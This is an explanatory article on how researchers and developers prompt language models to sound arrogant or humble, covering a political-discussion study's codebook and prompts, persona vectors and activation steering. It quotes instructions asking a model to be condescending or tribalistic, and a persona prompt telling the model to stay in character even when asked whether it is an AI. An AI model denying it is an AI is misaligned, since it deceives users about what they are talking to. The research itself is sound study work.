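# Prompting language models to adopt an arrogant or humble demeanour

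## What a demeanour instruction is, and what counts as arrogant or humble text

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. A developer or researcher can tell the model in plain English to speak arrogantly or humbly, without retraining it. Developers do this to give a product a character, and researchers do it to find out how a chatbot's manner changes its text and affects the people who read it. In the most direct study so far, *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people discussed abortion, climate change or immigration with chatbots given an arrogant, neutral or humble instruction.

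### System prompts, personas and demeanour

A demeanour instruction usually goes in the system prompt, standing text that the model receives before the user's first message and that sets how it should behave. *PromptPrism* (2025), a taxonomy of prompts, distinguishes system text from the user's messages, the model's replies and the output of tools. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that covers the company's published rules for its models and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, so a developer's demeanour instruction presumably works only within what those rules allow.

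A system prompt tends to mix several kinds of instruction. In a prompt for an imaginary railway station chatbot, "Answer questions about train times" sets the task. "You are a ticket clerk" gives a role, and "you are fifty and grew up in Leeds" gives a biography. Both are part of the persona, the character or identity that the model adopts. "Admit when you are unsure, and never talk down to passengers" is a demeanour instruction. It sets the clerk's manner, and a developer could reverse it without changing the other instructions.

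Published taxonomies make roughly these distinctions, though they don't always divide the categories in the same way. *PromptPrism* lists task, role and style or tone as separate components. *From Prompts to Templates* (2025), an analysis of prompts in real applications, merges profile, capacity, role and persona into one component because all four define the model's behaviour or identity. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) examined a collection of system prompts and found text about the AI's role and identity in over 40 percent of passages from prompts written for a specific purpose and over 25 percent of passages from general-purpose prompts.

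A demeanour instruction can cover more than "style or tone". *Promptile* (2026), another taxonomy, has a further category for instructions about how the model should interact with the user, which would include an instruction to ask questions before answering. An instruction to portray political opponents as evil also changes what the model asserts. Because a demeanour instruction can affect wording, conduct and content at once, it is harder to tell which of them produced an effect.

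D'Alonzo and colleagues kept the character's biography, the task information and the demeanour instruction separate. They wrote ten biographies, including one of a retired park ranger from Arizona who enjoys woodworking and one of a 24-year-old from Wisconsin who hates the cold and worries about grocery prices. The prompt also included information about the task, and a separate demeanour prompt made the character arrogant, neutral or humble, so the same ranger could appear in any of the three conditions. The separation is not perfect, because one biography describes its character as "often supportive and curious", which is itself a demeanour and fits poorly with an instruction to be arrogant. The software picked characters at random, so a biography like this should appear about equally often in all three conditions.

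Studies in which users are rude to a model test how the user's tone affects the accuracy of the answer, not the effect of a demeanour instruction. In *Mind Your Tone*, for example, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) put flattering, polite, rude or threatening phrases before multiple-choice questions and counted the correct answers. One model's accuracy ranged from 60.5 percent after flattery to 73 percent after a polite request.

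### Humility as owning one's limitations

Philosophers have given the humble side of the contrast a good deal of attention. Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015), in *Intellectual Humility*, define it as "proper attentiveness to, and owning of, one's intellectual limitations". The limitations they have in mind include gaps in knowledge, mistakes, a bad memory, missing skills and habits such as drawing hasty conclusions. To be properly attentive is to have a limitation come to mind when the occasion calls for it. Arrogant people are often oblivious to theirs, while servile people see hardly anything else, and humility lies between the two. Owning a limitation then involves four dispositions:

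- believing that one has it, and that its bad results are due to it;
- admitting it to others;
- caring about it;
- feeling regret about it, without hostility.

Part of the argument for this definition is that two rival definitions fail. The first is that humility means correctly judging how well founded one's beliefs are. Whitcomb and colleagues give the counterexample of a man who knows that his opinions on current affairs have no justification, but still makes proclamations about politics and turns hostile when anyone questions him. He judges his beliefs accurately and is plainly not humble. The second is that humility means underrating one's strengths. But someone can know exactly how able she is and still admit what she cannot do.

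The first of these cases has a close parallel in language models. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that a model may be well calibrated, in that its internal probabilities match how often it is right, while its sentences convey more confidence than those probabilities support. On this view, humility concerns what the model asserts, and good internal estimates do not guarantee it.

Text can show an admission of ignorance, but not the caring and regret that the philosophical definition also requires. Whitcomb and colleagues discuss a greedy manager who cultivates all the right dispositions because his company rewards them. They count him as humble but deny that his humility is a virtue. Cardiff University's *Intellectual Humility and Conviction* takes a stricter view of pretence, on which a person who only pretends to listen does not display the virtue at all. Experiments on chatbots need not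 settle which description, if either, fits a model that is following an instruction, because they measure only the visible signs. Calling a chatbot's text "humble" means that it contains those signs.

### The seven labels

To count the signs, D'Alonzo and colleagues used a codebook, a list of defined labels that annotators apply to texts. They adapted it from one that Guo and colleagues published in 2024 for conversations about religion, and revised it for Reddit posts about American politics. The final version has four humble labels and three arrogant ones.

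| Label | Side | What qualifies | Example from the codebook, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges personal beliefs | Humble | States a conviction openly, or gives an opinion in the first person, without contempt | A poster predicts a party split and marks this as an opinion |
| Engages respectfully with diverse perspectives | Humble | Responds thoughtfully to a differing view and grants that it has some validity or rationale | A poster dislikes a move but concedes that it can work as a negotiating tactic |
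| Recognises limitations | Humble | Admits that one's political knowledge, beliefs or sources may be incomplete or biased | A poster likes a diagram but is unsure what to conclude from it |
| Seeks out new information | Humble | Looks for knowledge, other perspectives or clarification, or asks a genuine question | A poster asks whether someone's research covered judges before 1900 |
| Tribalistic language | Arrogant | Casts opponents as inherently evil, less human or an existential threat | A poster describes one party as criminal-led and out to break democracy, and the other as its defender |
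| Condescension | Arrogant | Undermines others' views or intellect in an overbearing or dismissive way | A poster calls people who believe the Covid vaccines worked idiots |
| Close-minded absolutism | Arrogant | Expresses a conviction in strong, definitive language without engaging with other views | A poster insists, partly in capitals, that impeachment alone achieves nothing |

Some of the choices behind this list affect what "arrogant" means in the experiment. D'Alonzo and colleagues added a label for tribalistic language, which the codebook for religion lacked. They dropped a label for unsupported claims, because applying it would have turned the exercise into fact-checking. They also dropped labels that fitted fewer than one percent of the posts, including "overinflated expertise", for people who exaggerate their own credentials. The three labels that remain concern how a speaker treats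 other people and their views, so they don't cover boasting. A chatbot that called itself the world's leading authority on immigration, but belittled nobody and answered every objection with care, would earn no arrogant label, although most people would surely call it arrogant.

The humble labels are looser than the philosophers' definition. Only "recognises limitations" matches it directly, and that label fitted 8 of the 359 posts in the data, compared with 54 for "acknowledges personal beliefs". Whitcomb and colleagues would class considering other perspectives as open-mindedness, a separate virtue that often accompanies humility. One of them, Baehr (2022), later argued that some of the interpersonal qualities people associate with humility express other virtues, but that owning one's limitations is itself strongly interpersonal. In practice, a post can count as humble if it contains little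 more than an opinion introduced by "I think" and shows no contempt.

### Politeness

D'Alonzo and colleagues regard civility and the absence of toxic language as minimum requirements for a discussion, and humility as a higher standard. Civility can lead people to suppress justified anger or avoid hard subjects such as racism, whereas humility involves engaging with disagreement. They conclude that humility is "orthogonal to tone and sentiment", so a text with any degree of humility can be warm or angry, cheerful or grim.

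Four invented replies put this to the test. Each answers someone who supports rent control because it kept their mother in her flat.

| Manner | Reply | Labels that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Polite and absolutist | "Thank you for sharing that. Rent control always makes housing scarcer, and there is no other side to consider. Have a lovely evening." | Close-minded absolutism |
| Polite and humble | "Thank you for sharing that. I think rent control makes housing scarcer, but I have only read about two cities. What happened in yours?" | Acknowledges personal beliefs; recognises limitations; seeks out new information |
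| Harsh and absolutist | "Rubbish. Rent control always makes housing scarcer, and only an idiot would think otherwise." | Close-minded absolutism; condescension |
| Harsh and humble | "Rent control was a disaster on my street and I am still furious. But it did keep your mother housed, and I may be judging it by one bad landlord." | Acknowledges personal beliefs; engages respectfully; recognises limitations |

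The polite absolutist's thank-you does not make the reply any humbler, because respectful engagement requires granting the other view some rationale, and the reply grants none. The furious reply is humble despite its anger. So far, these examples are consistent with the claim of independence.

It holds up, however, only because the anger in the last reply is directed at a policy. If the reply ended with "you fool", the label for condescension would apply and "acknowledges personal beliefs" no longer would, since its definition rules out contempt. Contempt is surely a matter of tone, and the codebook refers to it in defining both arrogant and humble labels. Humility as the codebook defines it therefore doesn't depend on courtesy or the absence of negative feeling, but it does rule out scorn for people. An instruction based on the three arrogant labels will probably make a chatbot ruder as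 well as more closed to argument, and a reader could be reacting to either change.

Some evidence suggests that general measures of rudeness miss much of what the labels capture. D'Alonzo and colleagues first tried to detect arrogance with Perspective API, a tool that rates comments for attributes such as insult, toxicity and respect. This method had an F1 score of 0.23 for arrogant posts, compared with 0.14 for random guessing. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. The result is suggestive at most, because the data contained only 55 arrogant posts.

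### Hedging and conviction

Hedging is the use of words that weaken a claim or mark it as uncertain. It has long been associated with humility. Hannon and Kidd (2024), in *Is Intellectual Humility Compatible with Political Conviction?*, recall Montaigne's advice to temper rash speech with "perhaps", "I think" and "as far as I know". But hedging and humility can each occur without the other. Whitcomb and colleagues open with Mary, a very well-read woman who, when someone mentions an author she doesn't know, says flatly that she has never heard of that person. Her reply is a model of humility, though it contains no hedge. A chatbot that puts "perhaps" before the boiling point of water hedges without acknowledging any particular limitation, and if it does so everywhere, it comes closer to the servile extreme than to the humble mean.

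A harder problem is whether a humble speaker can hold firm opinions. If not, such a speaker would make a poor participant in politics, and a chatbot instructed to be humble might simply agree with everyone. Most philosophers and psychologists who write on the subject think humility and conviction are compatible. Hannon and Kidd accept that a person can hold strong political beliefs and be humble, but they give three reasons to doubt that this is the likely outcome.

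Humble people seek out opposing views, and research in political science links such exposure to lower political participation. They may also empathise more with opponents, and empathising with a view can lead people to drift towards it. Political questions are also so complex that people who judge their own knowledge accurately will often have low confidence in their opinions. Partisans have a further reason for doubt, because their opinions on unrelated matters such as abortion, the minimum wage and gun control tend to go together, which suggests that something other than evidence explains the pattern.

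The last argument seems the strongest, since it does not depend on how people react to disagreement. But it supports low confidence only where the evidence is poor, and allows conviction where it is good. The empirical findings are divided. Hannon and Kidd cite studies in which people who were humbler about politics tended to be less committed and less certain, and another in which humbler people held political views as strongly as anyone else. *People with strong political beliefs can still be intellectually humble, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports more recent research that found no meaningful relation between humility and the strength of political belief.

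The codebook treats strong conviction as compatible with humility. Guo and colleagues had a label for rigid language that implies a single absolute truth. D'Alonzo and colleagues, citing Hannon and Kidd, narrowed it so that a strong conviction counts as arrogant only when the speaker fails to engage with other views. A chatbot can therefore say that a policy is wrong, set out the best case for it, explain why that case fails, and still count as humble. Short replies are harder to classify. "That bill will never pass" is definitive and doesn't engage with other views, but five or six words leave little room to do so. This may help explain why annotators agreed less often about absolutism than about any other label in the final list.

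## How the instructions are written

D'Alonzo and colleagues wrote their three demeanour prompts by copying labels and definitions from the codebook, almost unchanged, after a short opening instruction.

| Demeanour | Opening words | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Humble | "Act in an intellectually humble way by incorporating any of the following attributes" | The four humble labels and their definitions |
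| Arrogant | "Act in an intellectually arrogant way by incorporating any of the following attributes" | The three arrogant labels and their definitions |
| Neutral | "Act in neutral way. Do not include any of the following" | All seven labels and their definitions |

The humble prompt is slightly stricter than the codebook. An annotator could apply "acknowledges personal beliefs" to a post that either stated a conviction without contempt or gave an opinion in the first person, but the prompt requires both. The model must also acknowledge the limits of its knowledge "explicitly", a word that is not in the codebook's definition.

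Some wording in the arrogant prompt suits an annotator better than a chatbot. The definition of tribalistic language refers to a narrative that "undermines productive dialogue and fuels division". The codebook uses this phrase to explain what is wrong with such language, but in an instruction it becomes a goal for the model.

### A choice of behaviours

The phrase "any of the following" means the model can follow the prompt by showing just one of the listed behaviours or any combination of them. The three arrogant behaviours can combine in seven ways and the four humble ones in fifteen. A chatbot given the arrogant prompt could be dogmatic in one reply and call the user's party evil in the next, and both replies would follow the prompt.

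This freedom is useful because not every behaviour suits every comment, and a chatbot that had to condescend, demonise and make pronouncements in every reply would soon sound mechanical. But it also makes the arrogant condition a mixture of behaviours in proportions set by the model, so an experiment built on it can estimate the effect of the mixture but not of condescension alone. In the same study, D'Alonzo and colleagues used a separate, more specific prompt to generate feedback on some participants' draft comments. They told the model to pick one humble characteristic and rewrite the comment to include it.

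The arrogant prompt doesn't rule out humble behaviour, so a chatbot following it could insult someone's intelligence and then ask a sincere question. The humble prompt has no general ban on arrogance and excludes contempt only within its definition of acknowledging personal beliefs.

### The neutral prompt

Only the neutral prompt consists of prohibitions, which follows from how D'Alonzo and colleagues labelled Reddit posts. They counted a post as neutral if none of the seven labels fitted, and 229 of the 359 posts were neutral. Their example of a neutral post reports that election workers left ballots unattended in a hotel lobby.

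Under the neutral prompt, the model must not give first-person opinions, admit that it might be wrong or ask genuine questions. It also must not express convictions in definitive language while ignoring other views, or engage respectfully with those views. This leaves little except impersonal statements of fact, which are normal in a Reddit post but odd as one side of a conversation.

The neutral chatbot therefore differs from a chatbot with no demeanour instruction, which can ask questions and admit ignorance, and often does. If the default persona already shows some signs of humility, comparing the humble and neutral conditions will overstate how much a humble instruction adds to an ordinary chatbot. Measuring the change from the default would require a fourth condition, in which the chatbots had a biography and a task but no demeanour prompt, and the experiment did not include one.

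### Adding the biography and the task

Each participant stayed in one demeanour condition, but a different character could answer each comment, so someone in the arrogant condition could get replies from an arrogant nurse and then an arrogant firefighter. The study's appendix gives the biographies and demeanour prompts separately but omits the assembled prompt, so the order of the parts is unknown.

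Some biographies suggest political opinions. One character paints murals about social justice, and the retired park ranger campaigns for land conservation and indigenous rights. These details could influence what a character argues about climate change or immigration, whatever its demeanour. Picking characters at random should balance this influence across the conditions, but it doesn't remove it from any single reply.

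The replies below are invented examples of how the parts work together and do not come from the experiment. They answer a comment that the government should stop subsidising solar panels because the commenter's electricity bill has gone up every year since the subsidies began. The character replying is one of the ten, a 50-year-old café owner who came to the United States from the Middle East as a teenager.

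| Prompt | Constructed reply | Labels that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Arrogant, with all three behaviours | "You people would let the planet burn to save ten dollars a month. Subsidies are the only answer and there is nothing to discuss. I run a café, so unlike you I know how to read a bill." | Tribalistic language; close-minded absolutism; condescension |
| Arrogant, with one behaviour | "The subsidies have to stay. Nothing else will ever bring bills down." | Close-minded absolutism |
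| Neutral | "Electricity bills cover the cost of generating power and maintaining the grid. Some states add a charge for renewable energy programmes." | None |
| Humble | "My café's bill has gone up too, so I see why you blame the subsidies. I still think solar is worth paying for, though I only know my own bills. Does yours show what the extra charge is for?" | Engages respectfully; acknowledges personal beliefs; recognises limitations; seeks out new information |

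Both arrogant replies follow the same instruction, but most people would find the first far more offensive than the second, which is merely blunt. If a model mostly wrote replies like the second, the "arrogant" condition would test dogmatism and contain hardly any contempt.

The café is missing from the neutral reply. The biography is still in the prompt, but a character who may not offer opinions has little reason to mention his business. An ordinary chatbot might well have asked which state the person lives in, and that question alone would have been enough to get the reply labelled humble.

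### Four ways to write the instruction

D'Alonzo and colleagues combined a trait word with a list of behaviours. Other researchers have described linguistic features or named a character known for the trait. The table gives an invented example of each method for the imaginary ticket clerk from the railway station chatbot.

| Method | Humble clerk | Arrogant clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Trait word | "You are a humble ticket clerk." | "You are an arrogant ticket clerk." |
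| List of behaviours | "Say so when you don't know the platform. Ask where passengers are going before you advise them." | "Treat every question as a foolish one. Never accept a correction." |
| Linguistic features | "Use 'I think' and 'perhaps'. Ask questions." | "Never use 'perhaps' or 'might'. Do not ask questions." |
| Character | "You are Socrates, who knew that he knew nothing, and you sell train tickets." | "You are Gaston, the conceited hunter, and you sell train tickets." |

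**Trait words.** A single word such as "humble" is the shortest instruction and leaves the most to the model, which has to rely on what it learned about humble people in training. *A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona* (Ross, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from IBM, a chatbot for programmers built on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code. Codex continued text instead of holding a conversation, so the team wrote the opening of a script in which a user talks to an expert assistant called Socrates, and the model supplied his next line.

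In informal tests, Socrates stated wrong answers as facts and sometimes refused to revise them when the user raised a legitimate objection. In response, the team added the word "humble" to his description and rewrote his sample answers. "Sure" became "I think you would do something like this", and "I would be happy to" became "I will give it a try". One new answer hedges even an undisputed definition, beginning "I believe that a palindrome is a string".

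Socrates also had a habit of quizzing users after answering them, so Ross and colleagues added an instruction not to quiz users or ask any questions except for clarification. They had chosen the name to make the dialogue feel more natural, and don't attribute the quizzing to it. But the historical Socrates is famous for questioning people as well as for professing ignorance, so the name itself may have worked as a small character instruction.

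Listing specific behaviours in the prompt gives the developer more control than only naming the trait, and makes compliance easier to check because an annotator can look for each item. It also replaces the ordinary meaning of the trait with the items on the list. A model told only to be "arrogant" would probably boast, but the prompt D'Alonzo and colleagues used encourages boasting only through its opening phrase about acting arrogantly.

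**Linguistic features.** An instruction can also specify the words and sentence types associated with a manner. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) wrote such instructions for chatbots that asked people to donate to a fictional wildlife charity. Research on language and status has found that people of higher rank ask fewer questions, say "I" less and "we" more, and use fewer words such as "perhaps" and "might". The authoritative chatbots were therefore instructed to avoid questions and "I" and to use "we" and "you" often, while the submissive chatbots were instructed to do the reverse.

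These prompts combined lists of features with directions about behaviour, such as speaking "apologetically and hesitantly". The contrast also differs somewhat from one between arrogance and humility. A speaker can be authoritative without belittling anyone, and the full prompt for one submissive chatbot includes instructions to defer to the user's better judgement and apologise repeatedly, which is closer to servility than to humility. The study is still a useful guide to method because several of the features it manipulates, especially questions and words of uncertainty, are also signs of humility in the codebook or in common usage.

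**Characters.** A developer can use a personality that the model has already learned from books and films. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested how well eight fictional characters, including Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, persisted in long dialogues. In their prompt, they tell the model that it is "embodying the role of" Gaston, a "charming and conceited hunter". They instruct it to speak from his perspective, engage with the user's questions, offer insights that only he would have, and stay in character even if someone asks whether it is an AI.

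A character gives the model a consistent voice in very few words, but the developer can't get the arrogance without the rest of the character. Gaston's description also covers his muscles, his pursuit of Belle, his manipulation and cruelty, his jealousy of the Beast and his eventual downfall. If a chatbot playing Gaston put users off, any of these might be the reason. In addition, his best-known form of arrogance is boasting, which the codebook doesn't cover.

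### Paired instructions

Some researchers write instructions in opposing pairs, so that they can compare answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 for their work on persona vectors, patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, reused and reprinted their instructions. There are five pairs for each trait. One of the pairs for impoliteness comes very close to the contrast between arrogance and humility:

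- "Use an authoritative tone that asserts superiority; don't hesitate to be condescending"
- "Maintain a humble tone that treats the user as an equal"

The arrogant instruction also specifies that the model should be condescending when it explains things, while the humble one rules out any hint of superiority. The accompanying questions are everyday ones, such as how to bake a chocolate cake or fix a leaky tap. Unlike in a political argument, the model has no opponent to defeat and can condescend only to someone who wants help.

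The other four pairs are less relevant. One overlaps with the codebook because it contrasts dismissive language with respectful acknowledgement of the user's perspective. The rest concern bluntness, impatience and a lack of pleasantries, so a result for "impoliteness" as a whole is only indirect evidence about condescension.

Arrogance about knowledge appears under another trait, hallucination (inventing facts). One pair of instructions tells the model either to sound authoritative regardless of what it knows or to state clearly what it does and doesn't know. The humble instruction closely resembles the codebook. The arrogant one goes further than the arrogant prompt of D'Alonzo and colleagues because it also asks for elaborate explanations instead of an admission of ignorance, which affects the answer's accuracy as well as its manner.

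With several pairs of opposing instructions, the result doesn't depend on one choice of words. Five pairs and twenty questions give researchers a hundred answers for each demeanour. D'Alonzo and colleagues used one wording for each demeanour, so a quirk in that wording would affect the whole condition. But a pair compares only two extremes, so researchers also need answers given under no instruction to tell which extreme moved the model further from its default.

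### Settings in consumer products

Chatbot apps often let people choose a manner without writing a prompt. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *From Fixed to Flexible* that ChatGPT gained selectable personalities with the release of GPT-5 in 2025. They also cite release notes in which OpenAI promised less flattery, fewer unnecessary emojis and a style like that of a helpful friend with a doctorate. ChatGPT's default manner is thus partly a design decision, which is another reason not to treat it as neutral. The companion platform Character.ai uses the character method, letting people talk to versions of figures such as William Shakespeare and Percy Jackson.

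A ready-made personality is easy to choose, but the user can't adjust its individual traits. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues built a prototype in which sixty people adjusted a chatbot's personality with eight sliders. The sliders had names such as Decency, Engagement and Subservience, and each ran from one to five. Each point on a slider had a written definition of the corresponding behaviour, and the software added the current settings to the prompt with each new message.

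None of the sliders controlled arrogance or humility, but the design addresses two weaknesses of the prompts in the political experiment. The sliders specify the degree of each behaviour, whereas D'Alonzo and colleagues never told the model how arrogant to be. They also keep the behaviours separate. Once a conversation had begun, participants could move only one slider per turn, so that a change in the chatbot's manner could be traced to that slider. A similar tool with separate sliders for condescension, tribalistic language and absolutism could show which of these behaviours people object to.

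### Evidence on which wording works

The most useful test would vary only how the demeanour instruction is written, keep the model, biography, task and user comments the same, and have annotators label the replies without knowing which wording produced them. None of the studies above did this for arrogance or humility, but they contain some evidence about whether particular wordings have the intended effect.

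Ross and colleagues report that their revised prompt made the assistant less overconfident and more willing to accept correction. But they added the trait word and the tentative sample answers together, so either could have caused the improvement. The samples seem more likely to be the cause, because Codex continued the pattern in its prompt. The final version of the prompt also dropped the word "expert", which may have helped too. Current chatbots are trained to follow direct instructions, so they might need the samples less.

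Genç and colleagues checked their prompts more formally, first by counting words. They simulated ten conversations with each of eight chatbots, which combined an authoritative or submissive style with an optimistic or pessimistic attitude and rational or emotional reasoning. Each conversation had ten turns, in which the simulated user always wrote "tell me more", giving 800 replies in total. As instructed, the submissive chatbots used "I" and other first-person singular pronouns more often (the correlation with authority was -0.81). Authority's correlations with "we" (0.45) and with expressions of certainty (-0.36) were not statistically significant, and the latter was, if anything, in the wrong direction.

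These correlations show that a model can follow one item on a list of linguistic features much more visibly than another. They do not prove that most of the instructions failed, because the reported significance levels imply that each correlation uses eight data points, one per chatbot. With so few points, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be significant.

They then asked 193 people to chat with one of the chatbots for three minutes and identify its style. Participants recognised optimism or pessimism 88.6 percent of the time, but authority or submissiveness only 59.1 percent of the time, with "I am not sure" counted as a wrong answer. The prompts for optimism and pessimism also relied on lists of words, so the use of word lists doesn't explain the gap. It probably arose because words like "wonderful" and "terrible" express an attitude directly, while a preference for "we" over "I" is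 a faint clue to status.

The rest of the prompt also mattered. Fewer than a quarter of participants recognised a submissive chatbot as submissive when it was also optimistic, compared with about 60 percent when it was pessimistic. Genç and colleagues suggest that optimism conveys confidence, which masks the signs of submission. If the same is true of humility, a developer who asks for a cheerful and humble chatbot may get one that people find confident instead of humble.

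Razdan and Balamurugan trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether it was answering under the instruction for a trait or under the instruction for its opposite. Averaged over seven traits, including impoliteness, and three fairly small models, the classifiers were 89.3 percent accurate on questions they had not seen and 88.0 percent accurate on an instruction pair they had not seen. The small difference suggests that several wordings of the same trait affect the model's internal activity in similar ways, although it doesn't show which wording changes the text most.

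## What the instruction changes inside the model

A demeanour instruction changes a model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a particular text. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. Researchers can sometimes produce a trait such as impoliteness by changing the activations directly, with no instruction in the prompt.

### Activations

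A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token. In the models that Razdan and Balamurugan studied, the list had between 1,536 and 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds an adjustment to the numbers from the layer before, and the model uses the final list to calculate how likely each possible next token is.

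The list for a token also depends on the tokens before it. If a system prompt tells the imaginary ticket clerk to talk down to passengers, the passenger's question produces different activations than it would without the instruction. "Obviously" might then become a more likely first word than "Certainly". Once the model has written "Obviously", that word influences the rest of the answer too.

A list of 4,096 numbers can be treated as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. If the points for arrogant answers tend to lie to one side of the points for humble answers, the direction from one group to the other represents the difference between them.

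### How to build a persona vector

Chen and colleagues' persona vectors are directions of this kind, and other researchers have adopted their method of finding them. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, followed the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta:

1. A second model writes five pairs of opposing instructions for a trait, and forty questions that give the trait a chance to appear. For empathy, one question asks how to support a friend who has just lost a job.
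2. Llama answers every question under all ten instructions, which gives 400 answers.
3. A third model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. The researchers keep answers above 50 if the instruction asked for the trait and answers below 50 if it asked for the opposite.
4. They average the activations over all the tokens in each remaining answer, separately for each layer.
5. They average these results within each group and subtract one group's average from the other's.

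For a single layer, the formula is:

**v** = average of **h** over answers with the trait − average of **h** over answers with the opposite

Here **h** is the averaged activation of one answer and **v** is the persona vector. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) used this formula for 53 traits, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used the same approach for 240.

To measure how far a new activation **a** lies along the vector, researchers project it:

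*s* = (**a** · **v**) / ‖**v**‖

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. ‖**v**‖ is the length of the vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

Suppose that each activation has two numbers instead of thousands, and that arrogant answers average (3, 1) and humble answers average (−1, −2). Subtracting the humble average from the arrogant one gives the vector (4, 3), which has length 5. A new activation of (2, 1) has a projection of (2 × 4 + 1 × 3) / 5, or 2.2. The arrogant average projects to 3 and the humble average to −2, so the new activation is much closer to the arrogant one. The midpoint between the two averages projects to 0.5, so a score of zero is not necessarily neutral.

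### Measuring a prompt before the model answers

Karny and colleagues tested whether a stronger instruction produces a larger shift. They had a model write system prompts that expressed each trait at levels from one to five, with five prompts per level. They then took the projection at the last token of each system prompt, before the response began, and compared it with the requested level.

The requested level accounted for 73 to 90 percent of the variation in the projections for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, but 56 to 57 percent for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and encouragement, and only 34 percent for hallucination. Of these traits, toxicity, whose opposite was labelled "respectful", is the closest to the contemptuous side of arrogance. Hallucination is closer to unfounded certainty, so the method may detect an instruction to be scornful more reliably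 than an instruction to sound sure.

These figures probably make the fit look somewhat better than it is, because Karny and colleagues used the same prompts to choose the best-fitting layer. They also compared the projections with the level requested in the prompt, not with the text the model then wrote. Because a prompt about toxicity contains words about toxicity, the projection could partly reflect those words instead of a change in the model's later behaviour.

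They also found that shorter prompts gave larger scores than longer ones with the same meaning. This would complicate a comparison of the political experiment's three prompts, which differ in length. The neutral prompt describes condescension in order to forbid it, and a projection could show whether this moves the activations away from condescension or towards it.

People may find it hard to predict how their prompts will affect a model. Karny and colleagues asked eighty participants to design a chatbot for emotional support and estimate its traits. The estimates differed significantly from the projections for eleven of the fifteen traits the researchers could analyse. But the researchers treated the projections as the correct answers, so some of the differences may come from errors in the projections.

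### Reading a trait is not the same as causing it

Razdan and Balamurugan's classifiers could usually identify which of two opposing instructions a model was following, so the activations must contain information about the instruction. That doesn't show that the information affects which words the model produces.

One reason for caution is that the activations were averaged over up to fifty tokens of an answer in progress. By then a model following the impolite instruction may already have written something rude, and the classifier could be detecting activations that reflect that rudeness but did not cause it.

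Razdan and Balamurugan also removed the most informative direction from the activations and trained new classifiers on what was left. Accuracy fell from 89 to 66 percent (chance is 50 percent), while removing a random direction made no difference. Most of the readable information therefore lay along one direction. The remaining above-chance accuracy might come from other directions, or from error in estimating the first, since each estimate used only 120 answers. They generated no text after the removal, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have become less impolite.

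Activation steering tests whether a persona vector causes a change in the text by adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activations as it writes. Zeng and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and had another model score the answers. At the strongest setting, steering raised the score for impoliteness by an average of 40.8 points out of 100, the second-largest increase among the 53 traits. They defined impoliteness as being blunt, curt, dismissive or needlessly harsh, which overlaps with condescension but doesn't require a claim to superiority. They did not compare this with random vectors of the same length, although a random vector seems unlikely to produce so much rudeness.

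By contrast, steering did little to increase humility. Zeng and colleagues tested "epistemic humility", meaning that a model is open about its limitations, separates facts from guesses and corrects itself readily. Both models scored at least 70 out of 100 for it without steering, and steering added no more than 10 points. The same was true of respectfulness towards children, which they defined as the opposite of being dismissive or condescending. If chatbots behave similarly in political discussions, an arrogant instruction could change the default persona much more than a humble one. But the questions about humility came from imaginary patients asking about their mental health, and developers have good reason to train models to be careful in that setting.

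Steering can also fail even when a trait can be read from the model's activations. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) looked for directions that matched the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. They had Llama 3.3 70B complete a personality questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, then related the scores to the model's activations. The resulting directions separated adjectives for opposite ends of each trait well. Steering could also make the model choose outgoing or reserved statements about itself when it had to pick five from a list of ten, but they saw little change in its open-ended answers.

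When the prompt described an outgoing character, steering stopped working, and the model chose outgoing statements however strongly Frising and Balcells steered it the other way. This suggests that a written description can override a steering vector, at least when both concern the same trait. The results for impoliteness may differ partly because Frising and Balcells added their vector only at the last token of the prompt, whereas Zeng and colleagues added theirs throughout the answer.

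### Prompting compared with direct changes

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting for fifty behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviours ranged from personality traits to impersonations of Marie Curie, and included narcissism. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, used a related technique that builds the steering direction into the model's weights, so that nothing has to be added as the model writes. They tested eight styles, including happy, concise, French and rap, but nothing resembling arrogance.

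| Measure | Prompt | Direct change |
|---|---|---|
| Bas and Novak: strength of personality traits, out of 100 | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Bas and Novak: strength of undesirable traits, including narcissism, out of 100 | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Bas and Novak: resemblance to public figures, out of 100 | 89.1 | 51.4 |
| Bas and Novak: coherence, out of 100 | about 88 | 49.3 |
| Xu and Sheng: answers in the requested style | 99% | 95% |
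| Xu and Sheng: answers that combine two styles | 75% | 92–95% |
| Xu and Sheng: quality of answers, out of 10 | 7.62 | 7.13 |

Prompting works better than steering for giving a model a single manner, because it produces the trait about as strongly and does less damage to the answer. In Bas and Novak's study, steered answers scored only 44 out of 100 for relevance to the question, compared with about 80 for prompted ones. However, their averages for coherence and relevance cover all trials, and may include steering so strong that the text became incoherent. If so, a carefully tuned vector would do better. Xu and Sheng tuned the strength of each edit and lost much less quality.

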